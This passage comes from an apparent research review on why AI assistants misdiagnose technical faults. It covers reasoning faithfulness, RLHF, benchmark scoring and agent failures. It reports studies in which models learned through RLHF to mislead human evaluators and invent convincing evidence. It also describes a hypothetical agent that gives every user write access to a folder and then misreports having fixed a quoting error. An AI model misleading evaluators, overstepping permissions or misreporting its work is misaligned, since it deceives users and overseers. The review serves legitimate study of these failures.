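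The main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains puzzles that have been difficult for language models.

| Questions | Correct before any change | Ignored the mistake | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
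| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the mistake in its written steps. The steps had little effect on easy arithmetic, where the model reached the right answer whatever they contained, but a false step in the puzzles often led to a false answer.

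Jia and Mu altered the arithmetic problems differently from the rest, so the table alone can't show that difficulty was responsible. The pattern within MMLU is better evidence because the format and the types of alteration stayed the same. Gemma followed the mistake in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. When they inserted false claims into the school arithmetic problems instead of changing numbers, Gemma still followed them only 6.5% of the time.

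The kind of mistake can still matter a lot. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed a changed number 64.5% of the time but a misleading sentence only 18.6% of the time, presumably because the later steps depended on the number but not on the sentence. But Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of what their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of mistake. That split seems too clear-cut, because their model treats multi-step arithmetic as its own level at the top of the difficulty scale and so may attribute to difficulty some of the effect of changing numbers there.

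A false premise usually comes early in a diagnosis, and Gemma followed early mistakes more often than late ones. Across all the questions, it followed 33.5% of mistakes a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through.

### A model trained to reason

Jia and Mu repeated the test on two more models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse on the questions than Gemma and followed the mistakes more often, in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, followed them in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. It got just 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right before any change, so it wasn't simply better at the questions.

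Jia and Mu think the model's training in reasoning taught it to check its own work. But the steps they altered were in the explanation the user would read, after the thinking text had ended. If the model could still draw on its thinking text, it may already have reached its answer there. The result would then show that the answer didn't depend on the explanation, but leave open whether it depended on the thinking text.

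Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations by hand and agreed in every case about whether the model had followed the mistake. However, in the randomly drawn part of the sample, they put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from Jia and Mu's own labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong when the answer was a word or a letter. The hand-labelled rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three datasets is unchanged, but the 40.9% in the table is probably too high. The split between ignoring and correcting a mistake is even less certain, because the share classed as ignoring ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

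The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, and all the questions had answers that a program could check. Jia and Mu also started with correct answers and introduced mistakes. In a misdiagnosis, the model has written the false step itself, and the question is whether replacing that step with a true one would correct the answer. A model that changes its answer when someone else inserts a mistake might be less likely to change it when its own mistake is corrected.

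### Removing a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested larger models, including commercial ones, by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. On 486 medical questions, deleting any single sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Deleting a sentence from GPT-5.4's reasoning about whether a film review was positive changed the answer 0.1% of the time.

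A model can need its reasoning as a whole without needing any particular sentence. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of school arithmetic problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding". Another explanation is that the remaining steps repeated the missing one or made it easy to reconstruct. Similarly, correcting one sentence in the deploy.sh case might have no effect if the thinking text states the false premise in three other places.

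At the other extreme, deleting a step changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 88.3% of the time on the film reviews. This figure is hard to trust because there were only two possible answers, so a model that picked one at random would change its answer only about half the time. Something else probably contributed, such as replies that the scoring program couldn't read.

Larger DeepSeek-R1 models also changed their answers more than 90% of the time on school arithmetic. This does not necessarily contradict Jia and Mu's 5.1%, because the two studies measured different kinds of dependence. A model may be unable to fill a gap in its reasoning and still be good at detecting a wrong number.

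### Can reasoning be informative if it isn't faithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone checks it in another way. In their view, a faithful explanation must name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. Published examples often don't meet this standard. In one kind of example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

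Barez and colleagues think written reasoning can be unfaithful partly because of how language models work. A model does many calculations at once but writes its reasoning as a single sequence of steps. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate total for numbers of that size. When asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning build methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. They don't recommend ignoring the reasoning, which they still see as useful for communication and monitoring.

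Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint studies confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a model told that a professor favours option A might write an argument for A without mentioning the professor, then base its answer on that argument.

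Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. For one small model and one kind of hint, this rose to about 90% at $k = 16$, which they take as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if a model mentions the hint with probability $r$ each time, the chance of at least one mention is

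$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts mentions the hint rises with $k$ whenever $r$, the chance that a single attempt mentions it, is above zero. With $r$ at 13%, the chance of at least one mention reaches about 89% after 16 attempts. But a person asking for help normally gets one answer, which in this example would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others, such as a brainteaser in an email exchange, took some working out. METR used a relaxed definition of faithful reasoning, which required the model either to mention the clue or to show every major step in using it. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written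 reasoning, METR found only three where the model plausibly did neither.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues so easy that the models often didn't mention them. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made the models unusually likely to mention them, but METR got similar results with prompts designed to make the models hide their use of the clues.

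METR and Barez and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. METR accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, and Barez and colleagues accept that the chain of thought may matter more on harder tasks, as Jia and Mu found. METR's result is reassuring for someone checking whether a model has done a particular thing that requires a lot of reasoning. It is less useful for finding out why an assistant blamed line 12, because a model may not need to reason to match a familiar error message with a familiar cause.

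### The closest experiments to troubleshooting

No study seems to have run these tests of faithfulness on troubleshooting questions. In *Fault-Free Profiles*, the small diagnostic model's final answer departed from its written analysis in 68% of runs, but nobody altered the analysis to see whether the answer would change. Three other 2026 papers come closer to such a test.

Skarich (2026), in *Poison Valleys*, gave models a programming fault to repair, a written hypothesis about its cause, and a written plan for fixing it. The hypothesis, the plan, or both could be wrong. In one task, a program had to claim several jobs from a queue together or not at all. The wrong hypothesis was that resetting each job by hand after a failure was as good as undoing the whole operation, and the wrong plan was to reset the jobs that way.

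| Task | Repairs that failed: wrong hypothesis, right plan | Repairs that failed: right hypothesis, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Job queue | 21.9% | 54.7% |
| Shortest route | 53.4% | 83.0% |

A wrong plan did much more harm than a wrong hypothesis. When the plan was wrong, adding the matching wrong hypothesis raised the failure rate by only 6.3 percentage points on the queue and 2.2 on the route, and the second increase was within the margin of error. The models relied more on the text closest to the action. But Skarich wrote both texts, and a model that had written the wrong hypothesis itself would probably have written a matching plan.

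In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) corrected claims that the models themselves had written. They examined 188 failed attempts by coding agents to change real software and traced a defect to a false claim in the thinking text in 127 of them. One agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether capital letters mattered and concluded, "Probably exact." The software actually converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals.

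The researchers replayed each attempt to just before the agent submitted its work, sent a message correcting the claim, and asked for a revision. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of 182 replays. Only 11.5% of the replays completed the task, partly because the work often had other defects.

The researchers interpret the 89.0% as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. The figure is good evidence that agents act on corrections, which is useful because a chat user can send a correction but usually can't edit the thinking text. But it doesn't rule out answer-first errors, because an agent that had chosen its code first and justified it afterwards might also fix the code when a user pointed out the relevant fact. In the other 61 failures, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect, and some defects arose only when the agent edited the code. False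 claims also appeared in 96.7% of successful attempts.

*STAR* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) comes closest to the right procedure. It describes a system that divides the diagnosis of a cloud failure into evidence, hypotheses, causal analysis and final report. When a diagnosis looks unreliable, the system tries a correction at one stage and reruns only the later ones. The paper reports that this repairs most wrong diagnoses within one or two rounds. But the system is built so that each stage feeds the next, and it looks for corrections that improve the result. Its success therefore doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant's answer depends on its freely written reasoning.

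### A test for deploy.sh

A proper test would need a model whose thinking text researchers can edit, usually an open-weight one. They would give it the error message and the script many times, keep the responses that blame line 12, and find the step where each goes wrong. Then they would correct that step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue, as Jia and Mu did with inserted mistakes.

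The choice of correction matters. "The disk carries noexec" gives the model a fact that the user never supplied, so the diagnosis might change simply because the model now knows more. A better first correction would be "Bash printed this message before it read line 12", which a model could have worked out from the message itself. The researchers would also need a control in which they only reword the original step, because cutting and restarting the text may change some answers by itself. If $q_0$ is the share of continuations that still blame line 12 after the rewording and $q_1$ the share after the correction, the effect of the step is

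$$q_0 - q_1$$

Suppose 90% of answers still blame line 12 after the rewording. If the correction reduces this to 20%, the advice depended on that step and the error was largely reasoning-first. If 85% still blame line 12 after the correction, the error was probably answer-first, or the false premise remains in an earlier step that nobody corrected.

In a second version, the prompt would contradict the reasoning. The user's message would include `findmnt` output showing noexec, while the thinking text would contain the false claim that the disk allows programs to run. A model that relies on its written steps should base its advice on that claim, while one that goes straight from the prompt to the answer should name noexec as the cause. A model that checks its reasoning against the evidence would also name noexec, but it should point out the contradiction first.

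To test whether the reasoning is enough to predict the diagnosis, researchers could show another model the thinking text without the prompt, cut off before the conclusion, and ask it which cause the answer will name. To test whether the reasoning is complete, they could add "a colleague thinks it's the quotes" to half of the prompts and check whether the responses mention the colleague when the diagnosis changes. In every version, they should score the diagnosis, not the fix.

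Any prediction of what such a test would find is an inference from exam questions. If Jia and Mu's link with difficulty also holds for troubleshooting, reasoning should affect the advice least when the message is familiar and the cause is common. For "Permission denied", a model may recommend `chmod +x` whatever it writes first. Reasoning should matter more for unusual faults, where a false premise could do more harm and correcting it could help more. The deploy.sh case has a familiar message but a less common cause, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. A model might treat it as an easy question and get it wrong for that reason, in which case correcting its written steps would do little to improve the advice.

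## Why does wrong advice sound convincing, and do readers catch it?

The user often has only the model's explanation to judge the advice by, whether or not the model relied on that explanation. The deploy.sh answer read well and expressed no doubt. Common training methods favour answers like this, and most of the tests developers compete on give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Training on approval

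Developers usually train assistants through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers get high predicted scores. The judgements record whether an answer looked good to someone with limited time. If an error is hard to see, training can make answers look better without making them more correct.

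In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that language models can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write Python programs for difficult problems. They knew which answers about the passages were correct because several readers with no time limit had settled the questions, and they could check the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

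People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes for each question about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

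| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all programs, evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

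On the passage questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, which revealed the error. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but was easier to recognize as wrong.

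The programming result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the model was trained to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This shortcut was partly justified because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple, and its results correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

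The passage questions don't have this problem, and the increase on them was larger. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. But both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and neither was diagnosing faults. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can have this effect, but it can't show how large it is in current assistants.

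### Doubt costs points

Raters can also influence how confident an answer sounds. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, reward models learn this preference, and training then encourages detailed fabrication.

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), suggests a slightly different preference, in which human raters disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. It compared plain statements with ones containing either "strengtheners", which express certainty, or "weakeners", which express doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Human raters also marked down expressions of doubt, and they slightly preferred plain statements to strengthened ones.

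For deploy.sh, "Line 12 has a quoting mistake" would then probably score better than "Line 12 definitely has a quoting mistake". Both might score better than "It could be line 12, but I can't tell how the disk is mounted", although only that answer would help the user find the fault. The scores come from older models, though, and a rater who knew about mount options might well prefer the third answer.

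A model may have a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right but not express it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers matched how often they were correct, but they matched less well afterwards.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

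Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models also rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The expected score for "I don't know" is 0. The expected score for a guess is never lower, and it is higher whenever the guess has any chance of being right, however small.

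Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for guessing becomes $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen probability $t$, we set the right side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.75 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as for "I don't know". The 2025 paper has a misprint that gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct value.

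With the invented probabilities for deploy.sh, a missing execute permission was 80% likely at first, but noexec was 69.4% likely after `chmod +x` had failed.

| Situation | Best guess | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has tried nothing | Missing execute permission | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| `chmod +x` has failed | noexec mount | 0.69 | −0.22 |

With the penalty, an assistant should answer in the first situation, but in the second it would do better to admit that it isn't sure and ask for the output of `findmnt`. Without the penalty, it should name noexec immediately, because asking a question earns nothing.

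The 2025 paper examined ten widely used language-model benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model changes real software to fix a reported problem and gets credit only if the result passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing invented facts.

This kind of scoring can rank the less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

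### What happened when models knew the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the penalty for a wrong answer in each question so that a model can decide whether to guess. In an equivalent version, a wrong answer scores 0, a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores $t$.

To see how scoring affects the incentive to reduce errors, they tested four models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For the results in the table, the questions did not mention any penalty. The first two columns give the share of right answers, and the last two subtract the share of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

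| Model | Right | Right, with safeguard | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that counted errors, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have had reason to leave it out. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 appears from the figures to have declined about a third of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%. Claude came last on accuracy but slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 once errors counted. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend this as a controlled comparison.

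With an open rubric, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the safeguard used there could hardly lose points by declining to answer. The instructions told the models always to guess, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the original safeguard with one that chose the better of two answers.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. If troubleshooting is similar, a user who writes "only answer if you're 90% sure" may get somewhat fewer wrong diagnoses, but the diagnoses the model does give may still be right less than 90% of the time.

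### Objections to the scoring argument

OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause the errors. The argument also depends on developers choosing data, training methods and models partly to raise their scores. That is very plausible, but the SimpleQA experiment shows only what developers have an incentive to do.

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) accepts that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. It argues, however, that penalties for wrong answers ignore how a model divides probability among the possible answers. Suppose two models both give a missing execute permission as the cause of the deploy.sh failure, but one assigns most of its remaining probability to a quoting mistake and the other to "I don't know". They receive the same penalty, although the second model assigns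 less probability to wrong causes. The paper proposes a score that takes all these probabilities into account. This could help researchers compare models, but a user normally sees only the answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that matters more for misdiagnosis. Their analysis of how errors arise assumes that the question and the answer are enough to determine whether the answer is right. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. The deploy.sh question has the same problem, because nothing in the user's message shows how the disk is mounted. The calculation about guessing still applies if we treat $p$ as the chance of being right given what the user has supplied. But the best response would then be to ask the user a question, rather than to say "I don't know."

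They also accept that real users rarely state a threshold, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. An answer such as "I'd guess noexec, and here's how to check" names a likely cause and expresses doubt, and a good scoring system would have to give it some credit.

### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The 27 October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from an assistant's mistakes, along with trying to avoid errors and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

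However, expressing uncertainty ranks fairly low in OpenAI's Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it was a guideline, ranked below the user-level rule to avoid factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues complain that OpenAI ranks outcomes only vaguely, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. In the version of their scoring where "I don't know" earns $t$, any $t$ between 0 and 1 fits this ranking. A model scored with $t = 0.01$ would offer a diagnosis that was 2% likely to be right, and one scored with $t = 0.99$ would hardly ever offer one. Ordinary accuracy scores don't fit the ranking because they treat no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad.

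The threshold should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up the meaning of an acronym with making up the weight limit of a lift. In troubleshooting, an unnecessary `chmod +x` is usually harmless, while an unnecessary repair of a failing disk can destroy the user's files.

### What 308 readers did

Training and scoring explain why an assistant might give a confident wrong answer. The best evidence here on how readers respond to such an answer comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, who asked 308 adults in the United States to answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to control what each participant saw.

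Each answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order and matched with random questions. Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. They could open the links but not search the web themselves. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

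The table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's.

| What accompanied Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. With sources, the increases were 6.5 and 8.7 points. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8 in the statistical model. This effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so explanations made people trust Theta more without noticeably helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

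Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. When it gave an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. Explanations made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did. In troubleshooting, a follow-up question might have revealed the missing fact.

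People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were wrong than when they were right. This is probably because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. These questions are unrepresentative of everyday ones, but quite similar to faults with misleading symptoms.

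### Did explanations do more harm than good?

Explanations increased overreliance, but they also persuaded people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected. The balance depends on how often the assistant is right. If $a$ is the share of its answers that are right, a reader's overall accuracy is

$$a \times (\text{accuracy when it is right}) + (1-a) \times (\text{accuracy when it is wrong})$$

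Readers who saw only Theta's answer were right 67.2% of the time when it was correct and 21.8% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation, these figures were 78.2% and 17.2%. At these rates, explanations would improve readers' overall accuracy if the assistant were right more than about 29% of the time. If the answer already had sources, adding an explanation would help only if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time.

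This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate assistant as they did to Theta, which they might not. Even so, an assistant that is usually right should probably keep explaining its answers. The explanations harm the minority of users who get wrong answers, and those users can't tell that their answers are wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 percentage points when the answer had no explanation and by 5.9 points when it had one. They also slightly increased agreement with right answers. Both effects are desirable, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

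When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though they made people less likely to agree with Theta.

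Kim and colleagues used real and relevant sources, which assistants don't always provide. Even a relevant source can support the wrong part of a troubleshooting answer. If the `deploy.sh` answer had linked to the manual page for `chmod`, the user would have found that the command does what the assistant claimed, but they would have needed the page on `execve`.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict the answers they supported. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The difference is encouraging, but it rests on only three questions, which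 may have differed from the others in other ways.

The finding fits well with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training removed some of the contradictions that had helped evaluators spot wrong answers. A misdiagnosis can also contain no contradictions, and a reader who checked the deploy.sh answer for them would have found nothing wrong.

Showing users the thinking text might expose more contradictions. In Young's experiments, models often mentioned a misleading hint in their thinking text but left it out of the answer. But thinking text is a long extra explanation, and some readers might trust an answer more simply because it comes with one. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 people already thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

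### Asking the assistant again

In that smaller study, participants thought aloud while holding real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, about three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of them. Their confidence averaged 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer, compared with 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

Participants then tried the same questions with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was probably wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

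ChatGPT made one of the errors when asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. It assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the result at first, then checked the sources and noticed the mistake. The step-by-step calculation did not help, because it started from this false premise.

The study had only 16 participants, too few to give reliable rates. Neither study tested troubleshooting, and professionals might be better at spotting errors in their own field. But programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study also missed many of ChatGPT's errors, and Python programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

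### Can't the user just try the fix?

People who try a fix can catch mistakes they would miss by only reading the advice. Someone who runs `chmod +x deploy.sh` learns within seconds whether the error message has gone, whereas someone who believes a false answer to a trivia question about Brazil may never find out. The result of trying a fix can also be good evidence about the cause, as it was when `chmod +x` failed in the earlier calculation.

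Whether a fix is worth trying depends on the same comparison as whether a model should guess. If a successful fix gains $G$ and a failed one costs $C$, trying it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If a suggested fix would save an hour when right and waste a minute when wrong, it is worth trying if it has more than a 1.6% chance of working. Most readers reasonably try a plausible fix like this without doing the arithmetic. But if a failed fix would do 99 times as much harm as a successful one would do good, it needs more than a 99% chance of working to be worth trying.

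Some of the bad advice described earlier, such as running a disk-repair utility on a failing drive before copying its data, belongs in the second group. Turning off Gatekeeper to run an unsigned app is also risky, because the user would find that it didn't work but might not think to turn the protection back on.

Problems also build up when a user tries one suggestion after another. Each failed fix may leave behind a changed setting or an extra package, so the machine gradually becomes less like the one the user first described. If the fault then disappears, the user may not know which change fixed it.

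A harmless trial can still be uninformative if the fault is intermittent. Suppose a water pump like the one in Marozzo and Liò's example fails to start one time in five, independently each time. After a repair that did nothing, it would still start ten times in a row with probability

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of the pump starting every time would not fall below 5% until the 14th try. Few people would test a pump that many times before crediting the assistant with fixing it.

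Even a test with a reliable result may not check the right thing. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could run every program, but some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. A user who tries a fix usually checks only whether the original symptom has gone. Running `bash deploy.sh` removes the symptom, so the result gives the user no reason to doubt what the assistant wrote about line 12.

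## What changes when the assistant can run commands itself?

An agent sees the result of each command at once, whereas a chat assistant has to wait for the user to try a fix and report back. The agent often runs dozens of commands before anyone looks at what it has done.

Being able to run commands could help a great deal with deploy.sh. An agent could run `ls -l deploy.sh` and `findmnt` within seconds, and the second command would show that the premise about the disk was false. But the same agent could instead rewrite line 12, run `chmod +x`, give every user full access to the folder when that didn't help, and then start the script with `bash deploy.sh`. It would then report that it had repaired a quoting mistake. The user would be left with the same misdiagnosis and a folder that anyone can write to.

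### How 1,184 runs failed

The most detailed evidence on how agents go wrong at the command line comes from a July 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues. They used Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands inside a container. The score depends only on tests of the container's final state.

The study covers seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Devstral 2. Each ran in three agent programs (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2), which pass the model's commands to the machine and return the output. Zhao and colleagues dropped incomplete runs and tasks that some model-program combinations had never finished, which left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks. Of these, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

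Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then read every failed run in full and decided the final labels, with a kappa of 0.83 for the cause of failure. That is good agreement, though reviewers who start from the same draft will probably agree more often than those who start without one.

For each failed run, the annotators looked for the *decisive error*, the mistake that determined the outcome, and labelled what had triggered it.

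| Trigger of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise about the task or the machine | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Reasonable plan, badly carried out | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
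| Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues report that in more than half of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. The share was above half for most of the 21 combinations of model and program, and ranged from 44% to 80%.

The 30.7% is not a misdiagnosis rate, because an agent can start from a false premise while building something, when there is no fault to diagnose. The categories also overlap. An agent that misreads an error message will usually form a false premise as a result, and the annotators had to choose one label, so misreading probably contributed to more than 4.4% of failures.

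The median failed run lasted 27 steps, each consisting of some reasoning and one action, and the decisive error came early, at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had reached *lock-in*, Zhao and colleagues' term for the point after which they saw no correct recovery. The median first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. Most agents had little time to recover, since the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was one step, although the gap exceeded ten steps in 239 runs.

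Lock-in is a judgement made in hindsight that the agent did not recover, which does not show that it could not have.

### "sudo: not found"

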